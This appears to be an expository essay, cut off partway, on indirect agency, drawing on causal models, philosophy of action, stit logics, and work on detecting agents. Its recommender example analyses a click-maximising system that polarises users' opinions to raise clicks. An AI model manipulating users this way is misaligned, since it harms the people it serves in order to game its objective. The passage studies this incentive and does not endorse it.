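# Agency Exercised Through Other People, Tools and Environments

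## What indirect influence is, and the causal ideas needed to analyse it

Indirect influence is the effect an agent has on an outcome through an intermediary, which may be a person, another AI system, a tool or an altered environment. A minister who signs an order influences events this way, and so does a programmer whose script runs every night. The subject has a long history in philosophy, law and statistics. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems can act only indirectly. A chatbot, for example, produces text, and any further effect depends on who or what uses that text.

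In AI safety, an "oracle" is a system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that such a system is still causally connected to the world, because it receives questions and gives answers. The entry adds that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could have a deep impact through those channels alone. Its answers can affect the world through a person, a tool or a changed environment.

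The most familiar way for a system to act indirectly is to persuade or instruct a person. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes the ordinary case, in which a chat model that keeps no memory between conversations gives an answer that changes what the user does. The user's response never reorganises the model's later behaviour, so the influence goes only from the model to the user.

A tool works differently from a person, who can weigh an instruction and refuse it. Suppose someone asks a model for a robot's control program and installs it. The program then runs without any such judgment, and it may move the robot for years without anyone needing to consult the model again.

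Influence through the environment is harder to see, and some of the better evidence for it concerns vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. One of the analyses it reviews attributes the rise to ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a method that estimates from comparable series what would have happened without the event. A speaker who has never used ChatGPT can pick up "delve" from colleagues who have. Written text carries influence in the same way. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models a public record that AI systems help to write and that later learners inherit.

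In practice the routes often combine. Before a model's draft enters the public record, a person has usually chosen to publish it and an automated ranking system has selected it for display. People also influence what the model writes in the first place. Models' overuse of "delve" seems to originate in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, so the habit speakers picked up from models may have begun with human raters.

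Cases like these raise the questions of whether the outcome is the system's doing and who is accountable for it. For example, a chatbot might give a nurse the wrong dose of a drug, which the nurse then administers. The chatbot's text made a difference to the patient, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot harmed the patient, or whether the nurse, the hospital or the developer is accountable for the harm. A falling rock can break a window without being accountable for it, and an employer may have to pay for what an employee did.

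The word "agency" has a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it, so chatbots and rocks both count as agents. In the narrow and more usual sense, agency covers only intentional action and what derives from it. If a person turns on a light, intending only to do that, and so alerts a burglar, then on the standard views alerting the burglar is still something the person does. It is much less clear whether the burglar's next move could also count as something the person does. Any answer will depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise, and causal models are the standard way to make such claims exact.

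### Equations, interventions and policies

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how the others determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame level equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame level multiplied by the meat's position (1 if on the grill, 0 if not). A graph of the model has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation includes it.

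An intervention sets a variable from outside. Suppose the gas is on high and the igniter is pressed, which would make the meat well done. Someone then overrides the burner and holds the flame at low. The modeller replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves the other equations alone. This is usually written do(flame = low). The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level doesn't change, because an intervention's effects travel only forward along the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way and has no essential connection with human action.

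Most systems of interest involve chance. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, place all the randomness in independent noise variables, one for each ordinary variable. Given the values of the noise, the equations determine everything else. We can therefore hold the noise fixed at the values it took on a particular occasion and ask what would have happened under a different action. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, give the example of a Mr Jones, whose sprinkler is on exactly when it is not raining and whose grass is green only if it gets water from the rain or the sprinkler. Today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. To work out whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off, we first infer from the running sprinkler that it is not raining. We then keep the weather dry and set the sprinkler to off,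 and the equations give grass that is not green. Questions like this are called counterfactuals, and answering them takes more than a record of how often sprinklers and green grass occur together.

The model does not yet include Mr Jones. A causal influence diagram adds him by sorting the variables into three kinds. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) draws the agent's decisions as squares, its utility (what it is trying to maximise) as diamonds, and everything else as circles. An arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it decides. The agent supplies the equation for a square by choosing a policy, which is a rule that takes what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness added, and returns an action. "Turn the sprinkler on when it is not raining" is a policy. An optimal policy maximises expected utility. Everitt and colleagues show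 that once the agent has chosen a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and one can intervene on it as in the grill example.

The formal difference between an agent's choice and any other event is small. The modeller writes the equation for an event, drawn as a circle, in advance, but leaves the equation for a choice, drawn as a square, for the agent to fill in based on its utility.

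### A recommender and its user

Everitt and colleagues discuss an algorithm that chooses posts for a user so as to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests. They do not want it to feed the user polarising content that makes the clicking more predictable. A very small version has three variables:

```
Post (decision) ------------------> Click (utility)
      |                                 ^
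      |                                 |
      +----------> Opinion -------------+
```

The recommender shows either a neutral post or a polarising one. The polarising post makes the user's opinion strong, and the neutral post leaves it mild. The chance of a click depends on both the post and the opinion. These are invented numbers, for illustration only:

| Post | User's opinion | Probability of a click |
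|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Mild | 0.5 |
| Polarising | Mild | 0.4 |
| Neutral | Strong | 0.8 |
| Polarising | Strong | 0.7 |

When the recommender shows the neutral post, the opinion is mild and the click probability is 0.5. If it switches to the polarising post, the opinion becomes strong and the click probability rises to 0.7. This increase of 0.2 is the total effect of the switch, and a randomised experiment on the two posts would measure it.

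The direct effect excludes any influence that passes through the user's opinion. To calculate it, we switch to the polarising post but keep the opinion mild, as it would have been under the neutral post. The probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a direct effect of -0.1. To calculate the indirect effect, we keep the neutral post but give the user the opinion that the polarising post would have produced. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an indirect effect of +0.3.

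This user likes polarising posts slightly less than neutral ones, whatever his opinion. Switching to polarising posts increases clicks only because it changes him into someone who clicks more on everything. A platform that measured only the total effect would see that the post performs well, but not why. Everitt and colleagues base their notion of an instrumental control incentive on the same indirect effect. Their notion concerns whether an optimal agent's choice matters to its utility through a given variable.

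The definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). An indirect effect cannot be isolated by holding variables fixed. Fixing the opinion removes the path through opinion, but fixing a variable cannot remove the direct arrow from post to click. Pearl therefore switches off a path instead of a variable, giving each equation either the old or the new value of the action, depending on the path under study. In one of his examples, the indirect path runs through another agent, a firm's competitor. If the firm is considering whether to conceal a decision from the competitor, it wants to know the decision's direct effect, without the competitor's reaction. If it is considering a bluff, in which the competitor believes in a decision the firm has not carried out, it wants to know the indirect effect.

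In the recommender example, the direct effect (-0.1) and the indirect effect (+0.3) add up to the total effect (+0.2), but this is not always so. Suppose that people with strong opinions were especially keen on polarising posts, so that the last number in the table were 0.9. The total effect would be +0.4, but under the definitions above the direct and indirect effects would still be -0.1 and +0.3. The missing 0.2 comes from the combination of post and opinion. Pearl shows that the simple sum holds in linear models, where such combinations play no part. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) restores the sum in general by measuring the indirect effect with the new action already in place. Here that means measuring it with the polarising post on the screen, which gives 0.9 - 0.4 = +0.5. Both definitions are legitimate, so whether "most of the effect went through the user" can depend on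 which one is used.

Evidence for the indirect effect is also hard to obtain, because two rows of the table describe combinations that the recommender never produces by itself. In this model, a neutral post always goes with a mild opinion, but calculating the indirect effect requires the click rate for a neutral post in a user who has the opinion a different post would have given him. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) calls such quantities cross-world, because they combine outcomes from different hypothetical worlds, and real experiments cannot observe them. A researcher could show neutral posts to people whose opinions are strong for some other reason, but would then have to assume that they click as this user would have clicked. Pearl states the conditions under which such estimates are sound. These conditions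 are assumptions about the causal structure, and more data of the same kind will not remove the need for them.

An effect is direct only relative to the variables in the model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If we add a variable for the user's irritation at polarising headlines, some or all of the -0.1 may turn out to be indirect as well. If we leave out opinion, the whole +0.2 becomes a direct effect of the post. How much of an outcome is counted as going through a person therefore depends on which facts about that person the model includes.

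The example also stops after one click. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* discusses DRN, a news recommender that selects a list of articles, records what the reader clicks and when the reader returns, and updates its policy before selecting again. Over many rounds, earlier posts help form the opinion the reader has when seeing each new post, but the three-variable graph represents only one round.

### The user as an equation

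This model assumes that the user makes no decisions, so only the recommender has a decision node (a square). The user's opinion is a function of the post, and his click is a function of the post, his opinion and some noise. Much of the analysis depends on treating the user this way.

People do not always behave like this. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) remarks that humans can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The user in the example is not one either, because the example fixes his equations regardless of what he learns about the recommender or the results of his clicks.

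If the user finds out that the platform picks polarising posts to harden his views, and he discounts them, his opinion stays mild whichever post he sees. He then clicks the polarising post with probability 0.4 and the neutral one with probability 0.5. The indirect effect is zero, the total effect is -0.1, and a recommender that maximises clicks does best to show the neutral post. The four probabilities of a click given the post and his opinion have not changed. Only the equation for his opinion has changed, because it now reflects his decision to discount the posts. Intermediaries who anticipate a system in this way can reverse which action best serves the system's objective.

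Recent models of recommenders give users some of this freedom. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a user's next opinion is a weighted mixture of his initial opinion, the opinions of the people around him and, if he clicked, the content the platform recommended. Clicking also brings him a benefit of his own, such as entertainment or knowledge, and he can respond strategically. He is therefore partly a mechanism, since his opinion follows an equation, and partly a chooser. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares clicking rules in a similar model and finds that the platform does best when the user keeps to a fixed rule and worst when he follows a decreasing one. In these models, a platform's gain from influencing someone depends heavily on whether he responds to being influenced, but the results do not show how many real users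 adjust their clicking.

The arithmetic does not determine which model is right for a given person on a given day. Philosophers treat this as a question about when a causal model is apt, which is the subject of McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*. For the recommender, the answer depends on what the user knows of the platform's aims and whether he would read or click differently if he knew more.

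## When bringing about another agent's act counts as acting

It is still unclear whether someone who alerts a burglar has also done what the burglar does next. Philosophers of action have used ordinary verbs such as "kill" to examine which consequences of an action we can redescribe as things the agent did. Logicians have used the phrase "sees to it that", which lets them prove what one agent can and cannot make another do.

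### Redescribing an action by its consequences

We do many things by doing something else. A man turns on a light by flicking a switch, and he flicks the switch by moving his finger, but he doesn't normally have to do anything else to move his finger. Philosophers call moving the finger a basic or primitive action. In "Agency" (1971), collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson argues that primitive actions are bodily movements, if we stretch "movement" to cover standing still and mental acts such as deciding.

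On Davidson's account, an event is someone's action if he did it intentionally under at least one description. For example, a man who spills his coffee on purpose has acted. So has a man who means to spill tea but spills coffee by mistake, because he intentionally emptied his cup. A man who spills his coffee because somebody jiggles his hand has not acted.

Joel Feinberg called the way we can stretch the description of an action to include its consequences the "accordion effect". In one of Davidson's examples, a man who moves his finger also flicks a switch, turns on a light, lights the room and alerts a prowler. Only the first step has to be intentional. In another, an officer presses a button to call for tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the battleship *Bismarck*. The officer has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he would not have done so if a wave had thrown him against the button. The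 effect also applies only to agents. When a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, not the bat.

Feinberg writes about the accordion effect as if an action could itself grow to include its consequences, whereas Davidson holds that there is one event and only its description changes. In his example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, so Davidson concludes that her killing of the king is the same event as the movement of her hand. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Alvin Goldman's view that alerting the burglar can be a separate action that turning on the light "generates".

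When someone acts through another person, the result depends on that person's action as well as on nature. In a footnote, Davidson considers a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to intentionally shoot Clifford dead. He says we certainly won't conclude that Jones shot Clifford, but we may or may not say that Jones killed him.

The redescription fails if Jones persuades Smith to shoot Clifford by telling him, falsely, that Clifford is planning to murder him. The fully stretched description is "Jones spoke, thus causing Smith to shoot Clifford, thus causing Clifford's death." This implies that Jones caused Smith to shoot, but not that Jones shot anyone, because "shot" describes how the death came about and Jones didn't fire the gun. Whether Jones caused the death depends on whether causation is transitive, meaning that a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect.

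It is less clear whether Jones killed Clifford. In the main text, Davidson says that causing a person's death is the same as killing him, which would mean that Jones killed Clifford if he caused Clifford's death. But in another footnote Davidson allows a weaker claim, limited to cases in which one person does kill another by causing his death. The weaker claim can't settle whether Jones killed Clifford, because we would need to know that he did before we could apply it.

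We could also deny that Jones caused the death. Davidson notes that someone might say causation is not transitive in such a case. This would fit awkwardly with his own theory that beliefs and desires cause intentional actions. Smith shot because he believed Clifford was coming for him, and Jones's lie produced that belief, so the causal chain has no obvious gap. But Davidson also remarks that nobody normally causes a person to do what he does of his own free will, so he may have thought Jones's success was unusual.

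Whether or not Jones killed Clifford, the shooting was not Jones's action. If a person's actions are all movements of his own body, Jones's action was speaking, and it was over before Smith pulled the trigger. We can describe the speech as getting Smith to shoot, and perhaps as killing Clifford, but moving the finger was Smith's action. If Jones had instead seized Smith's hand and squeezed his finger against the trigger, Smith would be like the man with the jiggled hand, and we could easily say that Jones killed Clifford. Davidson's account settles who did the killing when the intermediary is a mechanism, but not when the intermediary is a person acting intentionally. Courts have to decide such cases, and they have their own rules for intervening choices.

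### Seeing to it that someone else acts

Logics of agency leave out the differences between verbs like "shoot" and "kill". They relate an agent to a result, mostly without describing how the agent brought it about. One of the most prominent is stit logic (from "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and his colleagues developed.

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) sets out the usual model. Time branches towards the future, and a history is one complete course the world could take. Many histories pass through any moment. An agent's available choices divide these histories into groups, and choosing limits the future to one group. A statement is settled at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. An agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the chosen group. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (Grossi, Lorini and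 Schwarzentruber, 2013) describes this as p being true "regardless of what the other agents choose".

Stit logic also assumes that agents choose independently. Any choice open to one agent is compatible with any choice open to another at the same moment. As Lorini and Sartor (2014) put it in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, agents' choices can never deprive other agents of theirs.

Imagine that Jones decides whether to urge Smith on at the very moment when Smith decides whether to shoot. Independence means that all four combinations are possible:

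| | Smith shoots | Smith holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Jones urges him on | Clifford dies | Clifford lives |
| Jones keeps quiet | Clifford dies | Clifford lives |

If Smith shoots, he sees to it that Clifford dies, because Clifford dies in every square of the left-hand column. Jones cannot see to it that Smith does this, because the top row includes a history on which Smith doesn't shoot. For Jones to succeed, every square in the top row would have to be in a column where Clifford always dies. The top row crosses both columns, so Clifford would have to die in all four squares.

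The general proof works the same way. Suppose that A sees to it that B sees to it that p.

1. Call A's choice K. On every history in K, B sees to it that p.
2. Take any choice open to B at that moment and call it L. By independence, at least one history belongs to both K and L.
3. That history is in K, so B sees to it that p on it. B's choice on that history is L, so p is true on every history in L.
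4. L could have been any of B's choices, and B's choices together cover every history through the moment. So p is true on all of them, which means that p was already settled.

The converse also holds. If p is settled, everyone sees to it that p in this sense, and everyone sees to it that everyone else does. By the same reasoning, an agent sees to it that two and two make four, although this is not really something he does. Lorini and Sartor therefore prefer the "deliberative" version of the operator, which adds the condition that p was not settled. With this condition, the idea of making another agent act becomes contradictory. If A deliberatively sees to it that B deliberatively sees to it that p, the proof shows that p was settled, but B's action requires that it was not.

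Jones would normally speak before Smith chooses, but Lorini and Sartor prove that this delay doesn't remove the contradiction. Their proof uses another standard assumption, that nobody can choose now between histories that divide only later. Suppose Jones's words guaranteed that Smith would deliberatively see to Clifford's death at the next moment. The histories on which Smith shoots and those on which he holds fire divide only at that later moment, so Jones cannot choose between them when he speaks, and his guarantee must cover both. But then Clifford dies whatever Smith does, so Smith doesn't deliberatively see to the death.

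Logicians disagree about this result. Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, calls it a drawback of Belnap's original operator, because it rules out at least some notions of direct control. Lorini and Sartor think it correctly reflects the principle that an outcome can be attributed to an action only if it might not have happened otherwise. They are right that Jones cannot guarantee a free act. But when people say that someone made another person act, they rarely mean that the act was guaranteed. A robber with a gun makes a cashier open the till, even though the cashier could refuse. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out making someone act in the everyday sense.

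The result also depends on modelling Smith as having a choice. If Jones had hypnotised him, a modeller might treat the shooting as a consequence of Jones's words. The table would then have a single column, with Clifford dying in the top row and living in the bottom one. Jones would deliberatively see to it that Clifford dies, and Smith would deliberatively see to nothing. The logic is consistent with either table and has no rule for deciding which one fits Smith.

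This matters for definitions of responsibility that use the operator. Ramírez Abarca counts an agent as causally responsible for an outcome only if the agent is its "material author", and a persuader who does not guarantee the outcome is hard to describe that way.

### Operators for indirect action

An older family of logics uses the phrase "brings it about that" and does not require an agent to guarantee the result whatever everyone else chooses. Stig Kanger, Ingmar Pörn and Lars Lindahl developed it to describe social and legal relations. Carmo lists the rules that most versions share: if an agent brings something about, it is true; an agent who brings about each of two things brings about both together; logically equivalent descriptions of a result are interchangeable; and nobody brings about a logical truth.

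Under these rules, we can say that Jones brings it about that Smith brings it about that Clifford dies. We can also say that one agent brings it about that another does *not* do something. Carmo uses this form for a hospital rule that patients may not see their own medical records. The rule can be read as only denying patients permission to read their records, or as also requiring doctors to see to it that patients don't read them.

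The rules leave open whether Jones himself brings about the death when he brings about Smith's act. In *Indirect Action, Influence and Responsibility*, Santos and Carmo (1996) propose a separate operator for indirect agency and another for influence between agents. The first is used to summarise a successful, goal-directed social activity in a single statement about the agent who initiated it. They had organisations in mind, where a manager, for instance, may be responsible for a result that her staff produce.

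Carmo's later system has one operator for what an agent brings about directly and another for what he brings about in a broad sense, including effects that come later through other causes or institutional rules. A third covers what an agent attempts, whether or not he succeeds. In these terms, Smith directly brings about Clifford's death, and Jones can bring it about only in the broad sense.

This approach describes the case naturally, without assuming anything about whether Smith is rational, but it explains little. We can use the rules to record that Jones made Smith act, but not to determine whether he did. Because the rules leave out time and the particular action Jones performed, they also describe persuading Smith and squeezing his finger against the trigger in the same way.

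Carmo points out that nested statements cause trouble when we combine them with obligations. In many logics of obligation, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Suppose a fundraiser has a duty to get Smith to donate. "The fundraiser brings it about that Smith donates" entails "Smith donates", so under such a rule Smith would also have a duty to donate. Carmo finds this unacceptable and suggests defining obligation so that the rule doesn't hold.

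An act can also count as another agent's by convention, even if neither agent influences the other. Carmo expresses this with a "counts as" operator, which Marek Sergot and a colleague proposed in 1996. If a family authorises someone to sell its house, his sale counts as the family's. Whether one agent's act counts as another's depends on whose rules apply. Carmo imagines a group of Mafia killers with a code under which a killing by one member counts as a killing by all, but the surrounding legal system may not recognise it as such.

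### Influence through a later choice

Lorini and Sartor keep the stit operator but change what the influencer must guarantee. On their definition, one agent influences another to do something if he sees to it that every *rational* choice the other then has leads to the other doing it. The other agent must also still be able to do otherwise. "Rational" means only that the choice fits the agent's own preferences. They developed the idea at greater length in *A STIT logic for reasoning about social influence* (2016).

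In one example, two agents can choose from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. If the first agent eats the apple, only the banana fits the second agent's preferences. He has therefore influenced her to eat the banana without forcing her to, because she could still eat the pear.

Lorini and Sartor's account of influence relies on a view of freedom they take from the philosopher G. E. Moore. On this view, a person acts freely if she would have acted otherwise had she chosen to. Her choice can still have causes, such as her preferences, her options, or a threat of punishment. Anyone who thinks a free choice cannot have sufficient causes will reject this account of influence, or at least deny that the influenced act is free.

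Persuasion fits the definition of influence less easily than the fruit example does. Lorini and Sartor describe influence as adding or removing options, or changing their payoffs through rewards and punishments. Jones's lie instead changes what Smith believes about Clifford. We can still represent the lie, because the modeller marks which choices are rational at each moment, and can mark shooting as Smith's only rational choice after the lie and holding fire as his only rational choice if Jones keeps quiet. On that model, Jones influences Smith to kill Clifford.

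But the modeller has then assumed the most important fact, because the logic doesn't derive what is rational from Smith's beliefs. Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that it does not yet connect rational choices with preferences over outcomes. The assumption is also demanding, since *every* rational choice has to lead to the shooting. If it would also have been rational for Smith to call the police, Jones does not count as influencing him to shoot, even if Smith did shoot and would never have done so without the lie.

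In other respects the definition is too easy to satisfy. It concerns what Smith will do if he is rational, so it can hold even when he isn't. In the history where Jones lies and Smith irrationally doesn't shoot, Jones still counts as having influenced him to kill Clifford, even though Clifford is alive. To attribute a death to Jones, we would have to add that Smith chose rationally. The definition also holds if Smith was going to shoot anyway, so Jones could count as influencing him by doing something irrelevant, such as whistling a tune.

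Lorini and Sartor deal with the second problem by defining "strong influence", which requires that the other agent's act was not inevitable before the influencer chose. Jones strongly influences a rational Smith if Smith would not have shot Clifford without the lie, but not if Smith would have shot him whatever Jones did. In *Influence and Responsibility* (2015), they use influence to define the responsibility of someone who causes another agent to commit a violation, which they see as the core of accomplice liability.

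If we assume that Smith is rational and has one preferred option in each situation, his act depends on Jones's words much as the opinion of the recommender's user depends on a post, and an equation could describe this dependence. Lorini and Sartor can call the act Smith's own because he keeps his other options, but a rational Smith would act the same way without them. Lorini and Sartor can treat him as both a chooser and a mechanism because they assume in advance how he chooses.

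### Results that belong to two agents

On the accounts so far, the outcome belongs to Jones, to Smith or to each of them separately. It may instead belong to the two together. Troquard (2025) argues in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* that earlier logics handle groups rather crudely. In some, when a group brings something about, so does every larger group containing it. If Smith kills Clifford, then Smith and a passer-by also kill Clifford. In others, no larger group does, so a gang could never bring about something that a smaller group within it has brought about.

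Troquard starts from a relation he calls successful assistance. One of his examples is the comic strip *Peanuts*, in which Lucy is supposed to hold a ball steady so that Charlie Brown can kick it. Lucy successfully assists him if she brings it about that the ball gets kicked if he tries, and he does try. In symbols, with E for "brings it about that", A for "tries to bring it about that", and p for the result, agent i successfully assists agent j when

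```
E_i(A_j p → p)  and  A_j p
```

If one agent successfully assists another in bringing about p, then p is true, but it may be that neither agent brought it about alone. A pair of agents brings about p together if at least one of them successfully assists the other. For larger groups, the modeller specifies which patterns of assistance are enough, and every member must give or receive help within the pattern, which excludes a passer-by who does neither.

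Suppose Smith's gun has jammed, and Jones clears it as Smith takes aim at Clifford. Jones has brought it about that Clifford dies if Smith tries to kill him, and Smith does try. On Troquard's account, Smith and Jones bring about the death together, whether or not either does so alone. The account requires Smith to make an attempt, but the attempt need not be rational.

The lie works differently because it leads Smith to make the attempt. In the same notation, this is `E_Jones(A_Smith p)`, which means that Jones brings it about that Smith tries to kill Clifford. This is not assistance in Troquard's sense, and it doesn't imply that Clifford dies. If Jones tells the lie and also clears the gun, Jones has brought about both the attempt and its success.

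Troquard describes the assistant as aiming for the other agent's attempt to succeed, but his formula omits this aim. A gunsmith who repaired the gun a year earlier, knowing nothing of Smith's plans, may also have brought it about that Clifford dies if Smith tries to kill him. If so, the formula counts the gunsmith as a joint author of the death with Smith, just as it counts the man who cleared the gun.

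## Where the agent ends: tools, extensions and second agents

When Jones clears Smith's jammed gun, it seems obvious that there are two agents and one tool. Logics of agency start with a list of agents, and causal influence diagrams start with a modeller's choice of which variables to draw as decisions. Neither explains how to decide what counts as an agent, which is harder for other intermediaries. A car can seem like part of its driver while she is driving. A script that keeps running after its author has left the company seems separate from her, but unlike a person, it could not have refused the job. In 2022, researchers made two proposals for drawing these distinctions from the causal structure of the situation. Work from 2025 and 2026 examines whether the distinctions depend on the observer.

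### Optimisation at a distance

A simple way to separate an agent from its environment is to draw a boundary through a causal graph. Arrows that cross inwards are observations, and arrows that cross outwards are actions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out some problems with this method. Air molecules constantly bump into a person's hair, and those collisions cross the boundary, although we wouldn't call them actions or observations. People also move the boundary, as drivers do when they identify with the car instead of their own bodies. And we could draw a boundary around a rock, call everything it does an action, and say that the rock "wants" to do whatever it does.

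Wentworth's solution is to count something as an agent only if it optimises things far away from it. Two variables are far apart, in his sense, if many layers of other variables lie between them. For example, someone planning a party acts now to bring about an event weeks away, and the layers might be the state of the world at each moment in between.

Most details of what an agent does are lost as they pass through the layers. Wentworth bases this on what he calls the telephone theorem, after the children's whispering game. Over a long enough chain, the only information that gets through is what each layer preserves almost perfectly, which is usually a small summary of what went in. He suggests that the agent's actions are the contents of this summary. If the hospital chatbot gives the nurse the wrong dose in a polite paragraph, the number still matters when the drug reaches the patient's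 blood, but the politeness and layout don't. On this view, the chatbot's action is giving the number.

If the same summary passes through every layer, it doesn't matter much which layer we choose as the edge of the agent. We can say that the driver ends at her hands or at the car's bumper, because the car's route is the same either way. Wentworth adds that we could even stop thinking of the boundary as being in one place.

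The idea also gives a rough criterion for when an intermediary is an extension of the agent. The agent's boundary can include the nurse as long as she passes the number on unchanged. If she checks the dose and halves it, the number that reaches the patient comes partly from her. But a nurse who could refuse and never does passes the number on as faithfully as an infusion pump, so the criterion treats an obedient person and a machine alike. One commenter complained that Wentworth's picture has no long chains running from agent to environment to agent and back, which he considered one of the harder parts of agency. The reply was that the picture extends easily to two-way interaction.

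Wentworth had himself raised an objection to the idea when another researcher, Adam Shimi, first suggested to him that distance might matter. An agent that cares about a distant outcome X can score each of its available actions A by the value it expects to result:

```
u'(A) = E[ u(X) | do(A) ]
```

Dynamic programming, which works backwards from a final outcome to earlier choices, can produce such scores across any number of layers. An agent that maximises u' values only its own actions, yet it behaves exactly like one that values X. In the recommender example, a neutral post had a click probability of 0.5 and a polarising post 0.7. A system that values clicks will therefore choose the same post as a system that places no value on clicks but values showing a polarising post at 0.7 and a neutral one at 0.5.

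Wentworth answers that optimising something distant always amounts to optimising something nearby, but the reverse need not be true. Almost any system, including the rock, optimises its own actions in some sense, so the nearby condition is trivial. He acknowledges that he has not shown the distant condition to be any less trivial.

Even if he is right, his answer doesn't help us tell the two recommenders apart. To do that, we would have to change the user, for instance to the one who discounts polarising posts. A recommender whose goal is to get clicks will switch to neutral posts once it learns of the change, but one whose goal is simply to show polarising posts will not.

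Another commenter pointed out a similar gap to Wentworth, using the example of a rock coupled to a human who presses buttons depending on the rock's internal state. Distant events then depend on the rock. It seems odd to say that the rock and the human together are optimising something, because the human is clearly the optimiser. But a boundary around only one of them also seems wrong, since the human is using the rock to decide what to press. Wentworth replied that he had not tried to settle which boundaries are natural. He had given some necessary conditions and left out at least one other, that the optimisation should be robust to changes in the environment. He said that a rock doesn't look like an optimiser because it lacks this robustness.

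### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. They also describe experiments that would, in principle, find agents.

The experiments require a new kind of variable, called a mechanism variable. In an ordinary structural causal model, each variable has an equation. A mechanism variable represents that equation, so we can change how something works as well as what value it takes. An agent can learn about a change to a mechanism and choose a new policy, but when we change an ordinary variable on one occasion, the agent has already chosen its policy and can't adapt.

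Kenton and colleagues open with the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

There are three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, and these are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The same calculation for other settings gives:

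| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese should go right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. The experimenter can put the mouse in the same squares many times so that it learns each setting, and can read off its policy once its behaviour has settled. The procedure has four steps.

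1. Find the arrows. To test for an arrow between two variables, we hold all the others fixed, including the mechanism variables, and see whether changing the first affects the second. The mouse's policy changes when we change either the ice or the usual location of the cheese, so there is an arrow to the policy from each.
2. For each arrow into the policy, find out whether the mouse cares about the variable for its own sake. To do this for its position, we give the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it only cared about its position as a way of getting cheese. Nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so there is nothing similar to cut off, and the mouse goes on adapting to the cheese's location.
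3. Find out whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. We make its position independent of the direction it chooses. It now has nothing to gain from either direction, and it stops adapting to the cheese's location.
4. Label the variables. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy has passed both tests, which makes it a "terminal" arrow. The variable whose policy receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility. The mouse's direction is therefore a decision and the cheese is its utility. Its position is neither.

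The procedure produces a causal influence diagram, so nobody has to assume one in advance. It assigns decisions to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them to the same utilities, directly or through one another.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right diagram under certain assumptions. After each change, every agent must choose the best policy available, and it must not switch policies when it has nothing to gain. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Few of these conditions hold exactly for a real mouse, let alone a nurse. The proof shows that the definition is coherent, but not how well the procedure works when the assumptions are only roughly true.

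### A script, its author and a hired assistant

Suppose a shop posts an offer online at eight every morning because its customers read their messages over breakfast. Then the customers start reading their messages in the evening instead. This is a change in a mechanism, because the hour of posting now affects sales differently.

If a fixed script does the posting, it will keep posting at eight in the morning. It doesn't adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder.

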